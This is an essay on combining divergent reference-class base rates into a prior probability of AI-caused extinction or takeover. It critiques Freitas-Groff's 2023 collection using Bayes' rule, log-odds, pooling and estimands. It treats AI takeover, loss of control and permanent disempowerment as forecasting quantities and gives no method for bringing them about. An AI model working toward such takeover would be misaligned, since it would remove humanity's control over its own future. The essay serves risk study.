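# Combining divergent base rates into a prior probability of AI catastrophe

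## What does it mean to build a prior from reference classes?

A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before taking into account the evidence about that particular case. Forecasters often get one by finding a set of similar past cases and working out how often the event happened among them. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe, so the analyst has to decide which other events are similar enough to use. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses events that resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, to derive priors for AGI causing human extinction by 2070. These priors range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which events are counted and how they are combined.

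The higher number is more than 1,600 times the lower one. Statisticians have well-tested tools for combining estimates that disagree, and one question is whether those tools could turn a spread like this into a single usable prior. People also worry about outcomes other than extinction, the death of all humans. One is takeover, in which AI gains lasting control of what humans now control. "Catastrophe" is the general word for such outcomes, and authors differ on what it includes.

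### Base rates and the outside view

In their book *Superforecasting*, the political scientist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner explain the basic idea with an invented family, the Renzettis, in a passage reprinted in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015). You know many details about the Renzettis and want to guess whether they own a pet. Superforecasters (Tetlock's name for the people with the best records in his forecasting tournaments) first look up what share of American households own a pet, which was about 62%. They then use the details to adjust that number up or down.

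The reference class here is American households, a set of cases that includes the one in question. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in that class, which is 62%. Until the forecaster uses any details about the Renzettis, 62% is also the prior for them. A prior is a belief about one case, whereas a base rate is a fact about a group, so using the base rate as a prior means judging that the group is the right one to look at. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgement in the pet example, but most of the disagreement about AI is over which group to use.

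The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this way of starting the outside view, and contrasted it with the inside view, which works from the specifics of the case. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman had seen this himself in the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. He recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that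 he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. Fox had known this when he wrote down his own guess, which was much like everyone else's. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

The story is a good one but weak evidence for the outside view, and Kahneman himself calls the method's accuracy in this one case a fluke. He makes a more modest claim for it. If the reference class is well chosen, the base rate shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes it shows that the inside view is far off.

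Sources differ on how far a forecaster should then move away from the base rate. The Econlib piece says hardly at all, and that most people would forecast better if they gave up the news and relied on base rates alone. Tetlock and Gardner's *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (2015) recommends more of a balance. It gives the example of the economist Larry Summers, who doubled his employees' estimates of how long a task would take and then moved to the next larger unit of time, so that one hour became two days. This is a pure outside view, because it applies the same correction to every employee. If one of them astonished him by delivering on time, it would make sense to soften the correction for that person.

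Tetlock also recommends looking for comparison classes when an event seems to have no precedent. *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, from Good Judgment, the forecasting company he co-founded, gives the hunt for the warlord Joseph Kony as an example and describes uniqueness as a matter of degree. Freitas-Groff relies on this when he extends the method to AGI. He argues that on a new problem it seems best to use an approach that has worked on problems where people could observe the results.

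That is reasonable, but it extends evidence from forecasting tournaments to a different type of question. We know that starting from base rates helps in tournaments because their questions get answered. Tetlock and Gardner themselves warn against questions so cloudy that no method beats chance, such as predicting in 2015 who would win the 2028 presidential election. Extinction by 2070 is a much longer-range question. The outside view may still be the best place to start, but it has no track record on questions of this type.

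### From a prior to a forecast

A prior becomes a forecast when someone combines it with evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the exact way to do it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

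The posterior odds are the odds of the hypothesis after accounting for the evidence. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) has figures we can use to calculate the chance that J. Doe, an American chosen at random from those alive on 1 January 2000, died during that year.

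1. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died that year, so the prior is 0.87%. As odds that is 0.0087/0.9913, or about 0.0088.
2. Now we learn that Doe was 75 or older. Of the people who died, 57% were that old. Of those who survived the year, 5.6% were. The likelihood ratio is about 10.1.
3. The posterior odds are 0.0088 × 10.1, or about 0.089. Converting back, 0.089/1.089 gives 8.2%.

A direct count gives the same answer, since 1.36 million of the 16.6 million Americans in that age group died.

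Step 2 can count the same fact twice. If we had started from the death rate of people over 75, the prior would already have included Doe's age, and multiplying by 10.1 for age would have raised the chance of death to about 47%, which is absurd. An analyst who uses a fact to pick the reference class cannot use it again as evidence.

The same arithmetic shows why the spread in the AI priors matters so much. Suppose two people start at opposite ends of Freitas-Groff's range and then agree that some new evidence is ten times likelier (an invented figure) if AI is going to cause extinction than if it is not. The first person's probability rises from 0.01% to about 0.1%. The second person's rises from about 17% (odds of 1 to 5) to 67% (odds of 2 to 1). The first person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,000 just to reach the second person's starting point.

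### Why the comparison needs a logarithmic scale

A probability of 0.1% (one in a thousand) is a hundred times as large as 0.001% (one in a hundred thousand), though both look like "basically zero". On a one-metre ruler running from 0 to 100%, they would be less than a millimetre apart. If the event is the death of eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8 million at 0.1% and 80,000 at 0.001%.

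The solution is to plot probabilities by the logarithm of their odds, log₁₀(p/(1−p)). Each unit on this log-odds scale is a factor of ten in the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 6 (16.7%) | 1 to 5 | −0.7 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.0 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.0 |
| 0.001% | 1 to 99,999 | −5.0 |

In log-odds, 0.1% and 0.001% are two units apart, and Freitas-Groff's range runs from −4.0 to −0.7, a distance of 3.3 units. For small probabilities the odds and the probability are almost equal, so one unit is also very nearly a factor of ten in the probability. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses two pairs of probabilities to show how this differs from the ordinary scale. One in a hundred and one in a million are about as far apart in probability as 11% and 10%, but in log-odds the first pair is four units apart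 and the second less than a twentieth of a unit.

Logarithms also turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so a piece of evidence shifts everyone by the same amount, wherever they started. Arbital illustrates this with a blood test for HIV, using figures best treated as made up. One donor in 100,000 carries the virus, which puts the prior at −5. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 500, which adds 2.7 and brings the total to −2.3, or a chance of about 0.5%. Although the test is excellent, the donor almost certainly doesn't have HIV, because the base rate was so low.

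The log-odds scale cannot represent a probability of zero, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity. This is a practical problem when the outcome has never occurred in a reference class, as human extinction never has. Equal distances on the scale also don't mean equal changes in risk. Going from 1% to 10% and going from 0.0001% to 0.001% are both moves of about one unit, but the first adds nine percentage points of risk and the second adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention will care far more about the first, because expected losses depend on plain probabilities. Log-odds are still the right scale for comparing estimates and evidence.

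### One event, many classes

J. Doe belonged to two reference classes, Americans and Americans over 75, with death rates of 0.87% and 8.2%. The narrower class was an easy choice because it sits inside the wider one and has plenty of data. The choice is usually harder. Suppose the Renzettis live in a small apartment and have three children, and that 45% of apartment households and 75% of households with three children own a pet (both figures are invented). Neither class contains the other, and there may be no survey of families who fit both descriptions. Adding more details soon stops helping, because the class shrinks until it contains only the Renzettis. This is called the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different rate in each, and the data alone do not determine which rate to use. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether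 any general rule could.

The arrival of superhuman AI fits several reference classes with very different base rates. It is a new technology, and most new technologies have killed rather few people. It is also the arrival of a more capable kind of agent, and the arrival of humans went badly for many large animals. A third class is events that people predict will end in disaster, and its base rate is low. The Econlib piece dismisses forecasts of any specific major disaster because almost all of them fail.

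Each side in a dispute tends to pick the reference class that suits it, which critics call reference-class tennis. Freitas-Groff takes this objection seriously, but he argues that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of rates still gives some information about what range is reasonable. It also helps to know which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his own collection, the more weight one puts on what humans did to other species, the more worried one should be. He also addresses a complaint from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that people invoke the outside view to shut an argument down, replying that a base rate should open the conversation. These are fair answers, and they defend the use of several classes at once, but they leave open how to combine those classes into one number.

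### What pooling does

Pooling means combining several estimates into one by a fixed rule, the simplest of which is averaging. The usefulness of the result depends on whether the estimates were of the same quantity.

Two estimates of US pet ownership in 2025 disagree. The American Veterinary Medical Association found that 77.5 million households, or 58.6%, owned a pet, according to dvm360's *AVMA marks National Pet Week as US pet ownership reaches 77.5 million* (2026). The American Pet Products Association's figure, given in Petfood Industry's *Graph*, was 94 million, or roughly 71% of the about 132 million households implied by the first estimate. Unless the two bodies defined "pet" or "household" differently, they were measuring the same quantity, which has one true value, so the gap between their figures is error. The plain average, 65%, is a sensible estimate of the true share if neither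 survey deserves more trust than the other, and further surveys would improve it, provided they did not all share the same fault.

The average of J. Doe's two death rates, 0.87% and 8.2%, is 4.5%, which is not the death rate of either group. Even perfect records would not remove the gap, because the two rates really are different.

An analyst can combine different base rates into one prior if the case belongs to exactly one of the reference classes and each rate is weighted by the probability that the case belongs to that class. In 2000, people aged 75 and over made up 6.0% of Americans and died at a rate of 8.2%, while the other 94.0% died at a rate of 0.40%. Each group's share of the population is the probability that an American of unknown age belongs to it, so the correct prior that such a person died that year is 0.060 × 8.2% + 0.940 × 0.40% = 0.87%.

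The reference classes people propose for AI are much more like the death rates than the pet surveys. The share of large animals that died out after humans arrived and the share of cars that manufacturers recall measure different things, so more data on animals and cars will not make the two numbers converge. An average of them could serve as a prior only if the weights represented something, such as the analyst's confidence that each class is the right guide to AI, and the analyst cannot look those weights up in a dataset.

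## Which base rates have been proposed for AI extinction and takeover?

Freitas-Groff's 2023 collection of base rates for AI catastrophe appears to be the only systematic one. He calls it rough and asks readers not to treat its priors as final. Five of its six reference classes give a rate for extinction: known threats to human survival, newly capable species, current AI systems, defective products and past inventions. The sixth, governments and corporations, gives a rate only for takeover.

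For each class, Freitas-Groff averaged several rates for each of three periods: the first ten years after superhuman AI arrives, the first fifty years, and the AI's whole lifetime. These are his 50-year extinction figures, each a weighted geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale).

| Reference class | 50-year estimate | Roughly | Log-odds | Lowest and highest rate in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
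| Known extinction threats | 0.000365% | 1 in 274,000 | −5.44 | 0 to 0.056% |
| Newly capable species | 0.524% | 1 in 190 | −2.28 | 0 to 67% |
| Current AI systems | 0.139% | 1 in 720 | −2.86 | 0 to 0.104% (a misprint) |
| Product defects | 0.0645% | 1 in 1,550 | −3.19 | 0.000000021% to 58.5% |
| Previous technologies | 2.78% | 1 in 36 | −1.54 | 0.61% to 6.33% |

The highest estimate is about 7,600 times the lowest, a gap of 3.9 units of log-odds. Rates within a single class can differ even more, and those for product defects span more than nine orders of magnitude.

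### Newly capable species

This class starts from what happened when humans spread around the world. Between about 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, half of all megafauna species (very large animals, such as mammoths) died out soon after people reached them. If humans are the only species that counts as newly superintelligent, the base rate is 50%. But other animals are clever too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows none of them has caused a wave of extinctions. He therefore also averages over wider groups:

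- humans alone: 50%
- the 8 species of great ape: 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25%
- about 450 species of primate: 50% ÷ 450 = 0.11%

Dividing by 8 assumes that one of eight arrivals killed off half the megafauna and the rest killed off nothing. All three lines use the same fossil evidence, so the gap of almost three units of log-odds between the top and bottom lines comes entirely from deciding which animals resemble a superhuman AI.

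One argument for using the wider groups is that greater intelligence is evidently not enough for one species to wipe out another. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. But humans may be the exception because they are the most intelligent of the group, and a superhuman AI would be exceptional in the same way. Freitas-Groff grants this, and it makes the 0.11% figure hard to defend, because the arrival of another lemur species has little in common with the arrival of something more intelligent than every other animal.

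He adds other rates to the class. Megafauna lost 67% of their genera (the level above species), and about 16% of all mammal species could go extinct within a century, judging by their current status. He also includes mammals that people introduced to islands, since they bring capabilities the local wildlife has never encountered. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new herbivores did not raise it.

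Humans took tens of thousands of years to do their damage, so Freitas-Groff converts these rates into a 50-year risk using two timescales, which he weights equally. The biological timescale assumes that an AI moves as slowly as a species does, and the human-based rates then imply a risk of about zero over 50 years. The computational timescale measures time by the amount of thinking done. He estimates how much computation all humans had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions, and then the chance that AI will have performed as much. He puts that chance at 25% within ten years of superhuman AI and at 100% within 50. This timescale fits the whole prehistoric die-off into half a century, which is a strong assumption because it means that the pace of extinction depends on thinking and not on slower activities like building, travelling and fighting.

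Freitas-Groff uses the class mainly because people already argue this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends on us. Most arguments about AI risk are also arguments about intelligence in general, so they ought to apply to clever animals too. One objection is that animals died from hunting, disease and habitat loss, which may have nothing to do with how an AI would kill people. Freitas-Groff replies that these are all cases of a species expanding without regard for its neighbours. He has no firm view on whether the class gives too high or too low a rate. An AI's intelligence could exceed ours by more than ours exceeds other animals', but humans may get to design the AI, whereas animals did not design humans.

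The printed figures for this class are inconsistent. The species section gives 50-year means of 8.24% (arithmetic) and 0.907% (geometric), but the summary table gives 6.69% and 0.524%. The five-class table matches the summary table.

### Threatening inventions

No invention has ever caused human extinction, so a plain count gives a base rate of zero. Freitas-Groff avoids this with a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who starts out knowing nothing about a rate. Here it is the distribution Beta(0.5, 0.5), which works as if the analyst had already seen half an extinction and half a non-extinction. After n threatening inventions, k of which caused extinction, the estimated rate is

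(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

With k = 0 this becomes 0.5/(n + 1), or 1/(2 + 2n).

The estimate then depends on n, the number of past inventions that would have looked threatening, which Freitas-Groff calculates in three ways. Grouping inventions into distinct categories gives 5.0%, which implies n = 9. Counting them one by one gives 0.61%, or about 81 inventions. He also infers n from the share of today's emerging technologies that plausibly carry an extinction risk, which gives 6.33% and an n of about 7. The weighted geometric mean of the three estimates is 2.78%.

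Because every observation is a zero, the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumption. A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, is about as common as the Jeffreys prior. It changes the formula to 1/(n + 2), which raises the estimate from the nine categories from 5.0% to 9.1%. Freitas-Groff thinks his figures are too high and should perhaps serve as an upper bound, because they ignore everything else we know, such as that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Yet the nine categories, which give the highest estimate in the table, are also the class he thinks superhuman AI fits most obviously.

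His summary has another row for inventions, labelled "99th percentile", with a 50-year geometric mean of 33.4%. This row shows how high the extinction rate could be before our record of survival became very surprising. If each invention carries an extinction risk r, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 1% gives r = 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 40% for nine categories. Because this is an upper bound on the rate rather than an estimate, it should not be grouped with the other five figures.

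### Known threats, AI incidents and defective products

Freitas-Groff collected 16 yearly probabilities that other researchers had calculated for known threats, leaving out those based on judgement alone. The highest is for bioterrorism, at about 1 in 89,000 a year. He got this figure by extending a published power law for the death tolls of biological attacks to eight billion deaths. The probabilities for asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and climate change are lower, and the lowest is for a collapse of the vacuum of space, at 10⁻⁶⁶⁰. The geometric mean is 7.31 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or 0.000365% over fifty years.

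An extremely small entry, like the one for vacuum collapse, can greatly lower a geometric mean. With equal weights and the number taken at face value, that one danger would lower the mean of all 16 to about 10⁻⁴⁸. The summary lists the lowest value in the class as zero, and Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the smallest value above zero. He must have done this for vacuum collapse, because otherwise the class would have no usable average.

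He gives two reasons for using known threats as a guide. First, superhuman AI is another thing people argue could kill everyone, so it makes sense to check how such claims usually turn out once someone puts numbers on them. Second, extinction is hard to bring about by any route, because nearly everyone has to die at around the same time. But he expects the resulting figure to be too low, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, could pursue goals and seek out survivors. There is also a selection effect, since people can only live in a world where natural risks have so far been low enough for them to survive.

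Freitas-Groff based his estimates for the class of current AI systems on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. He fitted statistical distributions to the number of people killed and calculated the chance of eight billion deaths in a year. He did this twelve times, varying the type of distribution and which victims he counted. Nine of the fits gave a chance of zero. The other three used a Pareto distribution, which allows for very extreme events, and gave chances between 2.3 and 10.4 in 100,000.

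To calculate the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff replaced the nine zeros with the lowest of the three positive results. This made ten of the twelve numbers identical. With equal weights, their geometric mean is 2.78 in 100,000 a year, or 0.139% over fifty years, so the figure in the table comes largely from one curve. None of the twelve curves passed a test of fit to the data, and Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as fitting a square peg into a round hole. He counted at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed anyone.

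His summary gives a geometric mean of 0.139% and an arithmetic mean of 0.0718%, although a geometric mean can never be larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The geometric mean is larger here because he replaced the zeros only when calculating it. The 50-year maximum of 0.104% is also wrong, since it is lower than the geometric mean. It exactly matches the maximum in the 10-year table, so he seems to have copied it from there. Fifty years at the highest yearly rate comes to about 0.52%.

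For product defects, Freitas-Groff used American data on cars, drugs and meat. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, and 8.2% for a fault that could kill someone. Regulators or makers withdraw 1.35% of new drugs over safety. The lowest rate is the chance that a defect in meat kills the person who eats it, about 2 in 10 billion. This estimate assumes that the risk from recalled meat equals the official limit for acceptable cancer risk. The 10-year and 50-year figures are the same because nearly all defects are discovered within a decade.

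He considers this class the second least informative, after current AI systems. Recalls depend on what a society will tolerate as well as on how dangerous the product is, so a richer or more cautious country recalls more cars. It is also unclear which kind of defect corresponds to a failure that kills everyone. The high recall rates apply if any serious flaw in a superhuman AI would be fatal to humanity, but the relevant rates are millions of times lower if only an extraordinary flaw would be.

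### Takeover

Freitas-Groff measures takeover mainly as the share of available resources that a new kind of agent ends up controlling, which differs from the probability that it gains lasting control. Humans use about half of the world's land. People and their domesticated animals make up 4% of animal biomass but only 0.016% of all biomass, and he again divides such figures among apes and primates. The 50-year geometric mean for species is 0.0141%.

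The rates are much higher in the other classes. Governments and corporations are already superhuman agents in a loose sense. American government spending equals about 44% of GDP, and corporations hold more than half of global assets. Freitas-Groff puts their share at 29.4%, using a geometric mean, though he admits that it is hard to separate what an organisation controls from what its members do. Extending automation forecasts over fifty years puts AI's share of the economy at 55.8%. For past inventions, he switches from shares to probabilities and estimates a 9.2% chance that a major invention transforms the world as writing or the Industrial Revolution did.

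He was surprised most in the exercise by how much higher these rates are than the ones for extinction. They are higher partly because technologies have transformed the world several times but have never killed everyone in it.

### His weights and headline ranges

By default, Freitas-Groff gives every rate within a class equal weight. He gives less weight to rates that largely repeat each other, and sometimes more to rates for which he finds the intuitive case strong. Among the classes, he gives the most weight to species, then to known threats, and far less to the rest.

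The exact weights are in a separate spreadsheet, but his printed averages allow a rough reconstruction. Between the 10-year and 50-year tables, the arithmetic mean for species rises from 1.64% to 6.69%, and the overall average rises from 1.04% to 3.75%. The other classes barely change, so species must carry about 54% of the weight (2.71/5.05). Fitting his overall geometric means as well leaves a little over a third for known threats and about a tenth for the other three classes together. More than half of the prior comes from the species class, where the choice between humans, apes and primates can change a rate 450-fold.

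Freitas-Groff gives a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction. His overall 50-year average is about 0.03% using the geometric mean and 4% using the arithmetic mean, so the estimate depends heavily on which mean is used. He concludes that an existential risk in the single digits or low double digits of per cent is consistent with history. Only one of his rates, the share of megafauna that humans wiped out, supports a much higher risk. He also rejects the idea that AI risk is a case of Pascal's mugging, an argument that relies on multiplying a minuscule probability by an enormous loss.

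His prior for takeover is between 5% and 60%, with a mean of about 16% to 26%. He reports the 26% as a geometric mean, but it does not follow from his figures for the four classes, which give about 5% when weighted equally. If the species class has the largest weight of the four, that weight is at least a quarter, and the geometric mean cannot exceed about 11%. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since weights like his would produce a figure close to 2.58%. The range for the mean would then be roughly 3% to 16%.

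### Mass deaths and natural extinction

Others have calculated base rates for global disasters without using his collection. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt looked for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour, and found 11 such events since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. His draft version, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists them, and they include both world wars, the Spanish flu, the smallpox epidemic in Mexico in 1520 and the Bengal famine of 1770.

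Steinhardt estimates the rate of worse events from how frequency falls with size in the data. Above a death toll of 1%, a catastrophe's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its size, so one that kills 10% of people should happen a tenth as often, at 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance over 25 years. The deadliest event on the list since 1500, the Second World War, killed 3.1%. Only the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, both earlier, killed more than 10%. Steinhardt suspects that some of the apparent increase in catastrophes over time is due to poorer records of earlier periods.

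None of the 11 events involved AI, and no new technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale. Steinhardt accepts that this should lower our prior for AI. He attributes the disasters to huge natural events, organisms that copy themselves and adapt, and groups of people working together to gain land or power. AI can copy itself, and developers could train it to coordinate, so he thinks it has more in common with these causes than most technologies do. Using his own judgement rather than the count, he adds ten percentage points for AI to the 5% chance of a 10% death toll over 25 years.

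Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to bound the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, which gives a tighter but less certain bound. Using the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers that second bound to 1 in 870,000.

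Survivorship bias could distort these bounds. If humans had died out, nobody would be here to do the calculation, so a long record of survival might only show that we were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that humans must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they can study their own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds move by less than a factor of two, because under a high extinction rate the few species to reach science would mostly have done so early and would look back on a short history. The bounds fail only if science needs a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which the researchers find implausible, given that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

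An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.057% over fifty years. Four of the five estimates in Freitas-Groff's table are higher than that, all except the one for known threats. Adopting any of those four implies that AI is probably more dangerous than all natural hazards combined. That may well be true. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their bound does not apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, and they expect human-made risks to be greater than natural ones.

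The bound also limits how far Steinhardt's pattern can be extrapolated. If the pattern continued up to a death toll of 100%, which he does not suggest, the probability of extinction would be 0.02% a year, and we would expect about 40 extinctions in 200,000 years. The pattern must fail somewhere between the Black Death's toll and 100%, so we cannot get a base rate for extinction simply by extrapolating from a count of past disasters.

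### Newer work and the growth in AI incidents

Nobody seems to have published a comparable collection for AI since 2023. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, review the evidence on each possible cause of extinction. For natural hazards they still cite the bound of 1 in 870,000, with the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways early humans were not. For AI they report a survey of researchers and give no historical rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) rejects the method outright, arguing that AI has no precedents or close analogies, and takes its probabilities from people's stated views.

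The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the fullest case against these reference classes. It argues that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents tell us nothing about our main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. The first uncertainty barely affects Freitas-Groff's rates, because they describe what happens once superhuman AI exists. The second is a more serious problem. The animals that humans drove to extinction had not designed humans, so the species data cannot show how often a designer keeps control of something more intelligent than itself. Still, "nothing" seems too strong, because the record counts against the view that a more capable newcomer always wipes out everyone else and against the view that it never wipes out anyone.

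The class of current AI systems has changed most. Freitas-Groff's incident data end in 2022. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reported incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It describes these numbers as severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires them to report only serious ones. By the end of July 2026, the database's numbering had reached 1,618.

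These counts are a poor measure of how dangerous AI is. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and report it, and the report must then be picked up and judged relevant. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is more likely to pass these filters than slow or hidden harm. Editors also affect the totals. Atherton (2026) notes that some of the 148 entries added between May and July came from working through older news stories, so a large number of new entries in a quarter doesn't necessarily mean that AI was more dangerous during that quarter.

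A base rate also needs a denominator, which a count of incidents lacks. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing incidents by how much people use each kind of system, then correcting for late reports and surges of media interest. The choice of denominator could change the direction of the trend. The OECD's monitor, which gathers incidents from news articles, lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards, but they have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

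Many of the new entries have little to do with an AI escaping human control. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) categorizes 1,498 incidents from a June 2026 dataset. The largest group, 567 incidents, involves people using AI maliciously. Failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves account for 314, about a fifth of the total.

More incidents would do little to improve Freitas-Groff's estimate for this class. If the mix of mild and severe cases had stayed the same, the rise from 149 to 362 incidents a year would multiply the yearly risk by 2.4, adding 0.4 units of log-odds. The choice of curve matters far more, since different curves gave either zero or several in 100,000 from the same data. Researchers would need data on AI disasters with very large death tolls to determine which curve is right.

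## Do these estimates measure the same thing?

An estimand is the exact quantity someone is trying to estimate, including its outcome, population, period and conditions. Drug trials can have different estimands. One trial may measure how well a drug works if patients keep taking it, while another counts everyone who started it, including those who stopped. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025) warns that pooling such trials gives an ambiguous average that estimates neither quantity. It recommends defining a target estimand first and using it to choose studies. *Broad versus narrow research questions in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports that even in medicine, few people do this when they combine evidence.

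A natural target is the probability that superhuman AI causes the death of every human within 50 years of its arrival. The five estimates in the five-class table have labels close to this, but none of them measures it directly. One possible correction removes nearly half the log-odds gap between the highest and lowest estimates. Other corrections would need numbers that nobody has.

### Outcomes and populations

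Three of the five classes concern human extinction. The species class concerns the loss of other animals, and the product class concerns recalls and the deaths of individual users. Turning a recall rate into an extinction rate takes a second factor:

P(extinction) = P(defect) × P(extinction | defect)

Nobody knows the second factor, and using the recall rate alone sets it to 1. Freitas-Groff therefore expects the rate of recalls over a risk of death to be an upper bound.

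Known threats need a similar factor. Both bioweapon figures use a power law from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), in which the chance that a bioterror attack kills more than N people is N^(−0.5). For five billion deaths, that is about 1.4 in 100,000. The paper assumes one attack a year and that one in ten attacks on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, for example because society broke down, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. Freitas-Groff left out the one-in-ten step and extended the curve to eight billion deaths, which makes his figure eight times higher. Eight billion deaths would be extinction, but a curve fitted to much smaller attacks contains no information about how hard it is to kill the last people on remote islands.

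Other entries in this class use looser definitions. Seven of the 16 count "infinite impacts", which include a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors. The asteroid entries count collisions with objects more than 10 km wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that some scholars think people would survive one.

Even the extinction of a species can be hard to classify. A reader of Freitas-Groff's work suggested using other human species as a reference class, since they competed with *Homo sapiens* more directly than mammoths did. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 species, the Neanderthals, died out because of us, a rate of about 6%. He left the class out because the number was too uncertain. Climate change may have caused most of these extinctions, and some of the species interbred with ours instead of simply dying out.

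The estimate also depends on which population is counted. The 58.5% recall rate is for car models over fifty years. Only 25% of cars on the road are under a recall notice at a given time, and the figure for car components is 2.2%. An analyst has to decide whether a superhuman AI is more like a car model, a single car or a component. Similarly, 11% of major AI companies have had a critical incident, compared with 0.034% of all AI companies.

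### Shares of resources

Most of the takeover figures are shares of resources, which can't be read as probabilities. If the expected share that AI ends up controlling is 16%, AI might always get 16% and never take over, or it might have a 16% chance of getting everything and otherwise get nothing. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a level s is at most its mean divided by s. The chance that AI controls at least 90% of resources is therefore at most 0.16/0.9, or about 18%, and it could be zero.

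AI could also control resources while humans control the AI. Freitas-Groff says his range of 5% to 60% describes how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do, and that this doesn't rule out human autonomy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment more strictly, as humanity losing both its meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way of getting it back. Handing many decisions to AI does not meet this definition if people can take them back.

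None of the shares measures whether a loss of control is reversible. One of the rates for governments is the share of people who are citizens of some state, 99.9%, which is little evidence that states have taken over. The rates for the class of past inventions are probabilities, but of transforming the world rather than taking it over. These figures can't be converted into probabilities of takeover, so an analyst should leave them out of any pooling.

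### Years, centuries and events

Periods are easier to convert. If the risk of extinction is r each year, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − r, and the chance of surviving T years in a row is (1 − r)^T. The probability of extinction within T years is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^T

For known threats, r is 7.31 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 0.000365% over 50 years. Multiplying r by 50 gives the same answer because the risk is so small, but this shortcut overstates larger risks. Steinhardt's rate of 2% a year for disasters that kill 1% of humanity comes to 64% over 50 years, while multiplying by 50 would give 100%.

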